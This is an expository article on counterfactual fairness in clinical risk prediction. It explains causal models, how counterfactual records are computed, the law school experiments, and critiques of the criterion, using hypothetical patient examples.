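# Counterfactual fairness and its causal assumptions in clinical data

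## What counterfactual fairness asks of a clinical prediction

Counterfactual fairness is a standard by which a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with examples from car insurance, policing and law school. Researchers have since adopted it in medicine, where hospitals increasingly use computer models to predict what will happen to a patient.

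A hypothetical 58-year-old Black woman is about to leave hospital after treatment for heart failure. A model uses her health record to estimate a 27% chance that she will be readmitted within thirty days. The hospital sends a nurse to the home of every patient who scores 30% or more, so she gets no visit. Counterfactual fairness requires that her score would have been the same had she been white. If it would have been 33%, she misses the visit because of her race. Her score had she been white is hard to determine because much of the record behind it might also have been different, from her insurance to the tests her doctors ordered.

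### Risk scores and the records behind them

Her score comes from a clinical prediction model, a formula or program that estimates a patient's risk from the patient's data. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability that the patient will develop one later. Older statistical models use a few variables, while models built with machine learning may use hundreds.

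*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a national survey that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI inside their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals with such models, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks or likely course. About 74% evaluated models for bias, though only 57% did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that checks for bias has to decide what counts as bias, and counterfactual fairness is one possible definition.

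The data for a clinical prediction come from the electronic health record (EHR), which stores a patient's diagnoses, tests, orders, prescriptions and visits. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a model built by researchers mostly at Epic, which makes record software, and at Microsoft. They trained it on the records of 118 million patients, which together hold 115 billion medical events. Comet represents each patient's history as a sequence of codes from a vocabulary of 7,105, including 2,429 for diagnoses (one diagnosis can take up to three codes), 1,500 for procedures, 1,000 for laboratory tests and 289 for medication orders. Race has seven codes, and one of them appears near the start of every patient's sequence, beside sex and age. The vocabulary does not include clinical notes, images, vital signs or allergies.

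Statisticians call clinical data of this kind high-dimensional because each person has a very large number of variables. Every possible diagnosis and every test a doctor might order is a variable, even if it is blank for most people, and many recur at different dates. Waxler and colleagues put the number of possible future events in the hundreds of thousands.

Epic now calls the model Curiosity and says it will forecast outcomes including readmission within thirty days, cardiovascular disease and pancreatic cancer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, twenty health care organizations are working to validate the model, and Epic plans to build it into its record software. In the published evaluation of 78 prediction tasks, Waxler and colleagues measured performance across all patients together and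 left subgroup analysis for later work.

### Causes, descendants and structural equations

Working out what the woman's record would have contained had she been white requires an account of what causes what. A causal graph is a drawing of such an account. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly causes the second. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables it causes, directly or through others. The graphs used here contain no loops.

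Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, explain the vocabulary with a patient who has a serious disease. The severity of the disease influences which treatment the patient gets, and both influence whether the patient survives. Treatment is then a mediator, meaning that it lies on a causal path from severity to survival and carries part of the effect. Severity also affects survival directly, and one could isolate this direct effect by giving every patient the same treatment.

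The same graph contains a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate beyond any effect that one has on the other. If doctors reserve a strong drug for the sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often than those who do not, even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. Severity is the confounder because it affects both the choice of drug and the death rate. Comparing patients who did and did not receive the drug therefore does not measure the effect of giving it. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point to the randomized trial as the standard remedy, because the experimenter assigns the drug at random and so removes the arrow from severity to treatment.

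An arrow shows only that one variable influences another. How much, and in what way, is the business of a structural equation. In the notation that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a causal model has three parts, $(U, V, F)$. $V$ is the set of observed variables. $U$ is the set of background variables, unobserved factors that nothing in $V$ causes. $F$ is a set of functions, one for each observed variable:

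$$V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_{pa_i})$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the parents of $V_i$, and $U_{pa_i}$ for the background variables that affect it. The background variables and the equations together determine everything else about the patient.

Suppose that the number of visits the woman made to a heart clinic in the past year, $X$, depends on her race, $A$ (1 for Black, 0 for white), and on a background variable $U$ that stands for her own need for care and her readiness to seek it:

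$$X = 6 - 2A + U$$

In this equation, whose figures are again imaginary, being Black lowers the number of clinic visits by two, perhaps because clinics are farther away or insurance covers less. Visits are therefore a descendant of race, and a more detailed graph would show distance and insurance as mediators. The equation is a stronger claim than a regression of the same form because it describes a mechanism with a direction. Changing a patient's race while holding $U$ fixed would change the number of visits by exactly two, but changing the number of visits would not change the patient's race.

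An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. A counterfactual is the value that another variable would then have taken for the same person, with the same values of the background variables.

### The definition

With this in hand the definition is short. Let $A$ be the sensitive attribute, the characteristic on which a prediction should not depend unfairly, and $X$ everything else that the record shows. $Y$ is the actual outcome, such as readmission, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. According to Kusner and colleagues, $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if, for any $x$ and $a$,

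$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

for every value $y$ of the prediction and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. In words: given all that we know about this patient, her score has the same distribution in the actual world as in the world where her race had been different.

Both sides condition on the same facts, which appear to the right of the vertical bar. The condition includes $A = a$ even on the right-hand side, where the woman's race has been changed to $a'$, because her real record, including her race, is evidence about her background variables $U$. Kusner and colleagues first use the record to estimate $U$, then change the race and recompute the score.

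The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ marks an intervention that sets race to another value and gives clinic visits and every other descendant of race in the graph the values they would then have had. The model then scores this altered record. Changing only the race field would be a much smaller intervention. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, apply the definition to an intensive care alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They describe a counterfactually fair prediction as one that stays the same when one flips the protected attribute of each sample, which a reader could easily take to mean changing that attribute alone.

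The definition uses probabilities because $U$ can seldom be determined exactly from a patient's record, which may be compatible with several levels of underlying need. The equality must hold for every $y$, so equal average scores are not enough if the scores are more spread out in one world than in the other.

The background variables also make this a claim about one individual. Suppose the woman made five visits. By the equation above, her $U$ is 1, while a white patient with five visits has a $U$ of −1. Their records look alike, but the white patient had less need for care, or was slower to seek it, so comparing their scores would mix that difference up with race. The counterfactual comparison keeps $U$ at 1 and gives the woman the seven visits she would have made had she been white. Kusner and colleagues use a similar equation to show that a score can be counterfactually fair and still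 differ between two people of different races with identical records.

They also explain why they did not use a simpler causal condition, which would require the rate of positive predictions to stay the same whether everyone's race were set to one value or the other. That condition constrains only an average, so a system could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

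Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy. A model that gave every patient a score of 15% would satisfy the definition but be useless. Even a model that predicted every readmission correctly could fail. If being Black makes readmission more likely, for example because follow-up care is worse, then readmission is a descendant of race, and a prediction that always matches it also depends on race. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, an outcome that reflects unfair treatment is the wrong basis for a decision, and they would predict only from variables that are not descendants of race, which guarantees counterfactual fairness. In a hospital, this restriction can make the score less useful for assigning nurse visits, which do the most good for patients who will actually be readmitted, whatever the reason.

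### What other criteria leave out

The simplest alternative is to leave race out of the model, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness. But other variables carry the same information, and Xu and colleagues mention zip code, socioeconomic status and predisposition to disease. Kusner and colleagues use an example from car insurance to show that omitting race can even create unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than other drivers. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour will overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, putting race back into the regression removes the overcharge, because the model can then subtract the effect of race on the preference for red cars.

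Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: $P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$. A sepsis alert would have to go off for the same share of Black and white patients, even if sepsis were more common in one group. Loftus and colleagues, the same four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017, object that this can require treating otherwise very similar people differently because of their group. Xu and colleagues warn that the model may have to disregard clinically relevant characteristics and so become less accurate for everybody. Kusner and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analogue of demographic parity. They prove that a counterfactually fair prediction also satisfies demographic parity under certain conditions, chiefly that the relevant background variables can be determined exactly from the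 record.

Equalized odds compares groups only among people with the same outcome: $P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Y = y, A = a')$. A sepsis alert must flag the same share of patients who develop sepsis in each group, and falsely flag the same share of those who do not. This treats the recorded outcome as correct. Kusner and colleagues raise this problem for equality of opportunity, the part of equalized odds that covers people who have the outcome. In their example, a city predicts crime from arrest records, and the police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more heavily. A predictor can be equally accurate about arrests for every race and still reproduce the pattern of patrols. A hospital would face the same problem if its doctors overlooked sepsis more often in Black patients, since the data would record the missed cases as patients without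 sepsis.

Individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions, is closer to the counterfactual standard, but it relies on a measure of similarity rather than a causal model. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models group by group, restates the counterfactual requirement that the prediction must not change when one intervenes on the attribute, and adds that this must hold "under the true causal model".

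For the woman with heart failure, that model needs a causal graph that relates race, the entries in her record and any unobserved factors. It also needs a structural equation for each variable that race affects and a distribution for the background variables, so that one can work out how her record would have changed. Finally, it needs a sensitive attribute that one can meaningfully set to another value, and whether race can be is disputed.

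## Computing the counterfactual from structural equations

Given a causal graph, an equation for each variable and a distribution for the background variables, it takes three steps to compute what a patient's record would have contained had the patient been of another race. Kusner and colleagues adopt these steps from Pearl, and Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) give the same three in their survey, *Causal Machine Learning*.

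Abduction uses the record to update the distribution of the background variables $U$ from a prior, the distribution in the whole population, to a posterior, the distribution among people with exactly this record. Action replaces the equation for the sensitive attribute with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Prediction solves the altered equations using the posterior, which gives the counterfactual record and then the counterfactual score.

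### A patient with five clinic visits

A hospital wants to offer a support programme to patients with diabetes, and it treats frequent clinic visits as a sign of need. One hypothetical patient, a Black man, came five times in the past year. As in the heart failure example, the number of visits $X$ depends on race $A$ and on a background variable $U$ for need and readiness to seek care, but the figures are different:

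$$X = 10 - 3A + U$$

$U$ averages zero in both groups, so white patients make ten visits a year on average and Black patients make seven. In the abduction step, we solve $5 = 10 - 3 + U$ to get $U = -2$, so he makes two fewer visits than the average Black patient. The action step sets $A$ to 0, and the prediction step then gives $10 - 0 - 2 = 8$ visits.

If the hospital's score is $0.05X$, he scores 0.25 but would have scored 0.40 had he been white, so the score is not counterfactually fair. Using $0.40 + 0.05U$ instead makes the score counterfactually fair, because $U$ stays at −2 in both worlds and he scores 0.30 in each.

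The hospital cannot observe $U$, so it has to calculate it as $X - 10 + 3A$. Substituting this into the fair score gives

$$0.05X + 0.15A - 0.10$$

The formula now includes race. The term $0.15A$ offsets the reduction caused by the three missing visits, so a hospital that removed the term to ignore race would reintroduce the unfairness.

Here the five visits determine $U$ exactly, but they would not if chance also affected the number of visits. Suppose a missed bus removes one visit or a free appointment adds one, with equal probability. Five visits could then come from an underlying need of −1 with one visit lost, or from −3 with one visit gained. If a need of −1 is twice as common in the population as −3, abduction assigns them probabilities of two thirds and one third. The fair score is 0.35 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the weighted average is about 0.32.

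### A different equation with the same averages

The figure of eight visits rests on an assumption about how race acts. The equation above takes three visits from every Black patient. Suppose instead that being Black removes 30% of the visits a patient would otherwise make:

$$X = (10 - 3A)E$$

$E$ is again a background variable for need and readiness to seek care, and it averages 1 in both groups. The graph still has race and one background variable pointing to visits, and the average visits are still ten and seven. But abduction now gives $E = 5/7$, or about 0.714, and prediction gives $10 \times 0.714 = 7.14$ visits. The hospital's original score would have been 0.357, not 0.40, had he been white.

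The corrected score does worse under the second equation. It is still 0.30 for him as he is, but it would have been about 0.26 had he been white, so the formula that was exactly fair under the first equation now overcompensates him.

How much the choice matters depends on the patient:

| Visits by a Black patient | Had the patient been white: $X = 10 - 3A + U$ | Had the patient been white: $X = (10 - 3A)E$ |
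|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.14 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 17 | 20 |

The two equations give the same counterfactual for a Black patient with the average number of visits, but their results differ more the further a patient is from that average. A hospital that checked only the averages would miss these differences, which are largest for the patients who visit least and most often. The two equations also imply different spreads of visits among Black patients, so a large dataset could favour one of them. Other pairs of equations give different counterfactuals even though no data can distinguish between them.

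Even the simpler equation assumes that a person's error term would stay the same whatever value $A$ took. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, warns in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that experts can overlook this when they read an equation such as $X = A + \epsilon$. For the man with diabetes, it means that whatever keeps him two visits below the average for Black patients would also have kept him two visits below the average for white patients. The assumption is false if he stays away because a clinic once treated him badly for being Black.

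### One patient and the average

Abduction also separates a counterfactual from an ordinary prediction of an intervention's effect. Kaddour and colleagues explain that an intervention keeps the prior distribution of the background variables, while a counterfactual uses the posterior. Without abduction, we can use the first clinic equation to predict only that patients whose race is set to white will make ten visits on average, whereas abduction lets us calculate that this man would have made eight.

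The average effect of race on a prediction can be zero even when race changes individual predictions. Loftus and colleagues construct a binary predictor in which $U$ is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the rest. The prediction equals race, $A$, when $U = 1$ and $1 - A$ when $U = 0$. Half of the population would get a positive prediction whether everyone's race were set to 1 or to 0, so the average effect of race is zero. Yet every person would have received the opposite prediction had their race been different.

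The two can come apart the other way as well. Kusner and colleagues take the equation $X = A + U$ and a predictor $\hat{Y} = \lambda U$, where $\lambda$ is any number other than zero. They then measure the average effect of race among people with the same observed $X$:

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a), X = x] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a'), X = x]$$

The notation $do(A = a)$ marks an intervention that sets $A$ to $a$. People with $x$ and $A = a$ must have $U = x - a$, and people with $x$ and $A = a'$ must have $U = x - a'$. The difference between their predictions is $\lambda(x - a) - \lambda(x - a') = \lambda(a' - a)$, which is not zero. The counterfactual difference compares predictions for one person, whose $U$ does not change, so it is $\lambda U - \lambda U = 0$.

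As Loftus and colleagues put it, if $A$ is a cause of $X$, no individual keeps $X$ at a fixed level while $A$ varies, so the average compares different people. In the clinic example, an auditor who matched patients on visits would pair the Black man with a white patient who also came five times, whose $U$ is −5. The fair score gives them 0.30 and 0.15, so the auditor would report a racial gap of 0.15, even though each patient would have received the same score had their race been different.

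### Predicting from what race does not cause

The score built on $U$ is a special case of Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of the non-descendants of $A$. Background variables count as non-descendants because nothing in the model causes them, but race itself does not count.

The proof follows the three steps. Let $W$ be a non-descendant of $A$, and trace it back through its equation to its parents, then to their parents, until only background variables remain. $A$ appears nowhere along the way, because otherwise $W$ would be one of its descendants. Action changes only the equation for $A$, so every equation that determines $W$ stays as it was, and for each value $u$ of the background variables

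$$W_{A \leftarrow a}(u) = W_{A \leftarrow a'}(u)$$

Abduction uses the same actual record in both worlds, so the posterior distribution of $U$ is the same in both, and therefore so is the distribution of $W$. This equality holds jointly for all the non-descendants, so any function of them also has the same distribution in both worlds, as counterfactual fairness requires.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The score $0.05X + 0.15A - 0.10$ uses both race and a descendant of race, but it is fair under the first clinic equation because their effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues allow for such cases but note that the effects will not cancel in general. Similarly, Silva argues that a counterfactually fair predictor may use mediators, but only to infer the background variables or the values that the record would have had in each world.

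A predictor can be fair in this sense without being useful, so Kusner and colleagues add a procedure, FairLearning, for finding a good one among those that Lemma 1 permits. FairLearning requires a causal model $\mathcal{M}$ and training data that include each person's race $a$, record $x$ and known outcome $y$.

1. For each person, draw $m$ values of $U$ from $P_{\mathcal{M}}(U \mid x, a)$, the posterior that the causal model implies. Where no formula exists for it, the authors use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method of sampling from distributions that are hard to calculate.
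2. Replace the person's row in the data with $m$ copies, each carrying one of the drawn values.
3. Fit a predictor $g_\theta(U, X_{\not\succ A})$, such as a regression or a neural network, by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the error in predicting $y$. $X_{\not\succ A}$ stands for the observed variables that are not descendants of $A$.
4. For a new person, average the predictor's output over the posterior of $U$.

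With the chance events from the earlier example, about two thirds of the draws for the man with diabetes would be −1 and the rest −3. His race and five visits would affect the result only through those draws. The third step uses the outcome to train the predictor, but the outcome cannot serve as evidence about a person's $U$ because the outcome is unknown at the time of prediction.

An ordinary regression on visits and race would be much simpler, and it was enough in the car insurance example, where race had no influence on accidents. Kusner and colleagues show that it fails once race also affects the outcome directly. The regression still subtracts the effect of race on the record, but it also estimates the effect of race on the outcome and includes it in the prediction. In medicine, a direct effect of race on the outcome could come from worse treatment after discharge.

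FairLearning takes the causal model as an input and does not check it. Kusner and colleagues leave validation to other existing methods and describe three levels of assumption that a modeller can choose from.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed variables that are not descendants of the sensitive attribute. The modeller has to know which variables those are, but needs no equations. There may be few or no such variables; a health record, for example, contains few that race could not have influenced.

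At Level 2, the modeller uses knowledge of the field to postulate latent variables, which are unobserved factors such as a patient's underlying need for care. These influence the observed variables with some randomness, so the patient's record gives a distribution for the latent variable, as in the earlier example where chance could add or remove a visit.

Level 3 makes the model fully deterministic. A common choice is an additive error model, $V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i$, in which each variable equals a function of its parents plus a term for everything else that affects it. The modeller estimates each variable from its parents, subtracts the estimate from the actual value, and uses the remainder as an input to the predictor. The first clinic equation has this form, and −2 is the remainder. Level 3 extracts the most information from the record and requires the strongest assumptions.

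Silva describes another construction that doesn't require saying what $U$ means. It uses the value a variable takes in each world. For the man with diabetes, these values are five and eight, and they would be the same if he were actually white and hypothetically Black. Any fixed combination of the two, such as their average of 6.5, is therefore counterfactually fair, though the equation is still needed to compute the eight.

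In a recent variant, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) hold a latent variable fixed between the worlds, such as a student's ability, and redraw the remaining noise. The counterfactual is therefore a range of possible records. They assume that one can recover the latent variable exactly from the record and the sensitive attribute, and they redraw the noise because they take it to represent outside disturbances, such as a neighbour who distracts the student from homework. Under these assumptions, they prove that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of the latent variable. In clinical data, a patient's need for care would stay fixed, but a chance event such as a missed bus would be redrawn.

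### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from race, sex, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). A school might use such a prediction to choose among applicants. They believed that race and sex influence both the LSAT score and the earlier GPA, which left no observed variable for a Level 1 predictor.

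Their Level 2 model postulates a latent variable $K$ for the student's knowledge. With $R$ for race and $S$ for sex, the model gives each student an expected GPA ($\mu_G$), entrance score ($\mu_L$) and first-year average ($\mu_F$):

$$\mu_G = \alpha_G + \kappa_G K + \rho_G R + \tau_G S$$

$$\mu_L = e^{\alpha_L + \kappa_L K + \rho_L R + \tau_L S}$$

$$\mu_F = \kappa_F K + \rho_F R + \tau_F S$$

The $\alpha$ terms are baselines, while $\kappa$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ measure how strongly knowledge, race and sex influence each result. Actual results vary around the expected ones, following a normal distribution for the two grade averages and a Poisson distribution, which suits counts, for the entrance score. Knowledge has a standard normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. Its distribution was estimated for each student, and the first-year average was predicted from that estimate alone.

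The Level 3 model drops the idea of knowledge and gives each score an additive error:

$$\text{GPA} = \alpha_G + \rho_G R + \tau_G S + \epsilon_G$$

$$\text{LSAT} = \alpha_L + \rho_L R + \tau_L S + \epsilon_L$$

"Counterfactual Fairness" predicts each score from race and sex, takes the residuals as estimates of $\epsilon_G$ and $\epsilon_L$, and uses them to predict the first-year average. The errors must be independent of race and sex but may correlate with each other.

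The Level 2 model uses an exponential function for the entrance exam, so race multiplies a student's expected score, whereas in the Level 3 model race adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The clinic equations differed in the same way. A student's counterfactual entrance score therefore depends on which model is used, and the paper presents both as reasonable accounts of the same data.

Kusner and colleagues trained their predictors on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the rest. RMSE is a typical distance between the predicted and the actual grade, so lower is better. It was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with the additive errors, and 0.929 with latent knowledge. They describe this as a small sacrifice of accuracy.

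Whether it is small depends on how predictable these grades are. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) and *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the comparison on 20,412 white, Black and Asian students from the same survey, with race as the only sensitive attribute. Both added a predictor that makes the same guess for every student.

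| RMSE of predictor | Kusner and colleagues | *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everybody | not reported | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| All features | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| Without the sensitive attributes | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Latent knowledge | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.904 |
| Additive errors | 0.918 | not reported | not reported |

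In both later papers, using all the available information lowers the error by less than 0.06 compared with a constant guess. The latent-knowledge predictor loses a considerable share of that improvement, about 64% in the 2023 paper and about 37% in the 2024 one. It predicts better than a model that merely omits race in one paper and worse in the other, so the exact loss of accuracy from requiring fairness is uncertain even on this much-studied dataset.

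Generali Lince and colleagues also used the law school data, comparing Black and white students. Their method adjusts the output of an existing predictor. It ranks each student among those of the same race and the same latent ability, then assigns the student the average of the predictions at that rank across the races. With ability estimated from the 2017 Level 2 model, this reduced their measure of counterfactual unfairness to about 1% of its original value and raised the error by 5%, whereas predicting from latent ability alone raised the error by 9%. When they estimated ability with a neural network, their method left 20% of the unfairness by the corresponding measure. They caution that bias may persist if the estimate of ability is not fully separated from the sensitive attribute.

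No one could observe the grades that a student would have earned as a member of another race, so Kusner and colleagues tested for fairness by assuming that their own Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data and used it to generate artificial students, first with the students' actual race and sex and then with other values. They compared the distributions of predicted grades from the two predictors that were not designed to be counterfactually fair. Whenever race changed, the predictions of the model with all features shifted, and those of the model without race and sex shifted less. Neither model's predictions changed much with sex, because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to the two scores. The other two predictors are fair by Lemma 1 if their causal models are right, but the experiment did not test this independently.

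The authors anticipated the complaint that their approach was bound to perform best under these conditions. They replied that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions, to see how the methods behave with a limited number of observations. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a demonstration, but it gives a law school or hospital no evidence that the equations describe its own applicants or patients. Later work faces the same problem. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* treats the 2017 Level 2 model as the true model when measuring fairness on the law school data. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) acknowledges that no true causal model is available and tries two candidate graphs for each dataset.

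Artificial data can show what happens when the causal model is wrong, because the experimenter writes the true equations. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* reports an experiment on generated data in which one variable was an effect of the outcome. The latent-variable method received a graph with the arrows around that variable reversed, which allowed it to use the variable for prediction. The distance between predictions for different values of the sensitive attribute rose from 3.07 to 3.79, where zero means no difference. The prediction error fell slightly, from 1.34 to 1.30, so a developer who compared the two graphs by accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

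## Specifying the causal pathways through a patient's record

The clinic examples needed only one arrow from race, to the number of visits. A health record can hold thousands of variables, and a developer who wants to compute a counterfactual record has to decide whether and how race could have influenced each one. An arrow from race usually represents something people or institutions do because of a person's race, such as a doctor interpreting a complaint differently.

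### How race reaches the record

*A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) draws on clinical research into several of these routes to predict four diseases from hospital and insurance records. Some routes begin long before a patient sees a doctor. For example, unequal exposure to pollutants and other hazards can make people ill. Type 2 diabetes is more common among Black than white Americans, which Kashyap and colleagues attribute chiefly to socioeconomic disadvantage, citing a 2025 analysis of national survey data among other work. A high blood sugar reading that arises this way accurately records a real illness.

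Other pathways affect how much the hospital knows about a patient's illness. People with poorer access to care, or less trust in it, tend to use it less, and their records are less complete because a hospital collects data only when someone comes in. In the data, a patient with undiagnosed diabetes looks like a patient without diabetes.

After a patient arrives, a doctor chooses which tests to order. If doctors order a blood test less readily for Black patients with the same complaint, the result will be missing from their records more often, and a model can learn from whether a result is missing as well as from its value. Kashyap and colleagues give no figures on racial differences in test orders, so a developer would need to check the hospital's own data for this pattern before drawing the arrow from race to test orders.

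Clinicians may also interpret the same symptoms differently depending on a patient's race or sex. According to two studies that Kashyap and colleagues cite, the later from 2019, clinicians overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients because they interpret these patients' mood symptoms differently. A 2024 study found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to receive this diagnosis after psychosis. Comparisons of real patients leave some doubt about whether the groups were equally ill. An experiment on sex and lupus, an autoimmune disease, avoided this problem by showing clinicians symptom profiles that were identical except for the patient's sex. The clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in men.

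The diagnoses in a patient's record are often also what a model is trained to predict. A developer training a model to forecast schizophrenia, for example, uses recorded diagnoses as the correct answers, so a misreading of symptoms can enter both the patient's history and the outcome label.

Race can influence a patient's record by so many routes that a Level 1 predictor, which may use only observed variables that race does not influence, can use almost none of the record. Kashyap and colleagues call this approach infeasible for health records because most clinical variables could be descendants of the sensitive attribute. For the woman with heart failure, the developer would have to discard her diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits. That leaves little besides her age and sex, so she would get the same score as every other 58-year-old woman on the ward.

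### Whether every route is unfair

Levels 2 and 3 let a developer use these variables after removing the influence of race. But removing that influence may also remove information about who is ill, as a small screening example shows.

An imaginary clinic has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients and measures a blood sugar index $G$ for each of them. Susceptibility to diabetes, $U$, is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and worse living conditions add four points for Black patients ($A = 1$):

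$$G = U + 4A$$

Patients have diabetes if their index is above 92, which is true of 120 Black and 80 white patients. The clinic has 200 follow-up appointments, so it can reach everyone with diabetes by offering one to each patient above 92.

This rule violates counterfactual fairness. A Black patient with a $U$ of 90 has an index of 94 and gets an appointment, but had he been white, his index would have been 90 and he would not have got one. To satisfy the criterion, the clinic has to select patients on $U$ alone, which it can calculate by subtracting four points from every Black patient's index. The 200 patients with the highest $U$ are those above 90, with 100 from each group. All 100 Black patients have diabetes, but only 80 of the white patients do. The clinic therefore misses 20 Black patients with diabetes and gives their appointments to 20 white patients without it. No other rule based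 on $U$ alone would find more cases on average, because a patient with a $U$ between 88 and 92 is equally likely to be a Black patient with diabetes or a white patient without it.

The living conditions behind the four points may be unjust, but the patients still need treatment for the resulting illness. Leaving such conditions out of a score may already do harm. Kashyap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which several existing diabetes risk formulas appeared to underestimate Black patients' risk, probably because the formulas omit social and economic circumstances.

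Subtracting four points would be right if they came from a faulty meter that reads too high for Black patients, because diabetes would then depend on $U$ alone. The equation $G = U + 4A$ is the same whether the four points come from the meter or from illness, so the clinic needs a graph with illness and measurement as separate variables to know whether to subtract.

Philosophers have raised the same objection with other examples. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, imagines a transport department that predicts applicants' accident rates from their driving ability. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and hence a protected attribute, and it lowers driving ability. The prediction would have been different without the impairment, so it is not counterfactually fair, yet few people would call it unfair to consider how well someone can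 drive. Beigang concludes that counterfactual fairness is not necessary for fairness, and proposes that an attribute may influence a prediction only as much as it influences the outcome itself. The effect on the outcome is

$$\alpha_{Y|a} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow a}(U) \mid A = a, X = x) - P(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) \mid A = a, X = x)$$

and the prediction passes if $\alpha_{\hat{Y}|a} \leq \alpha_{Y|a}$, where $\alpha_{\hat{Y}|a}$ is the same difference for the prediction. For the Black patient with a $U$ of 90, race makes the difference between having diabetes and not having it, and also between getting an appointment and not getting one. The two effects are equal, so the rule based on the index passes.

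This test has two weaknesses in a hospital. It treats the recorded outcome as correct, so a model could pass by overpredicting schizophrenia in Black patients by exactly as much as clinicians overdiagnose it. It also mainly catches predictions that give an attribute too much weight. Beigang counts a prediction that ignores a relevant attribute as fair, and on that reading the rule that missed 20 Black patients with diabetes would also pass. That may be acceptable where a high prediction leads to someone losing a driving licence, but here a high prediction leads to care.

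Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, agree that counterfactual fairness fails as a complete theory of fairness. They repeat an example in which a company needs a fluent Spanish speaker and tests applicants' Spanish. Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied the language, fails the test but would have passed had he been Hispanic. Loi and colleagues defend the narrower claim that a person has suffered discrimination only if the probability of the same treatment would have been different had the person belonged to another group. A counterfactual difference is therefore necessary for discrimination but not sufficient. They also hold that discrimination can be justified on balance. If a company's new machinery requires workers to be at least 1.75 metres tall and many women lose their jobs as a result, they think the company discriminates against women,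 but that this might still be acceptable if safety regulations required the machinery and no other was available. On this account, failing the counterfactual test is a reason to investigate why a clinical score differs.

### What the criteria cost, and permitting some routes

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study decisions with a limited budget, such as which applicants a college should admit. They divide causal definitions of fairness into two families. One limits how far the effects of decisions may differ between groups, for instance by requiring equal admission rates among students who would graduate if admitted. The other, which includes counterfactual fairness, limits the effect of attributes such as race on decisions.

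They prove that both families almost always lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another policy exists that everyone within a broad class of preferences would favour. "Almost always" is a technical term meaning that exceptions exist but make up a negligible share of the possible cases. In the college example, the class includes everyone who values academic preparation and diversity or is neutral about either. A college that adopted any of the common causal definitions would have fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than it could have had. Under one prominent definition, it would even have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

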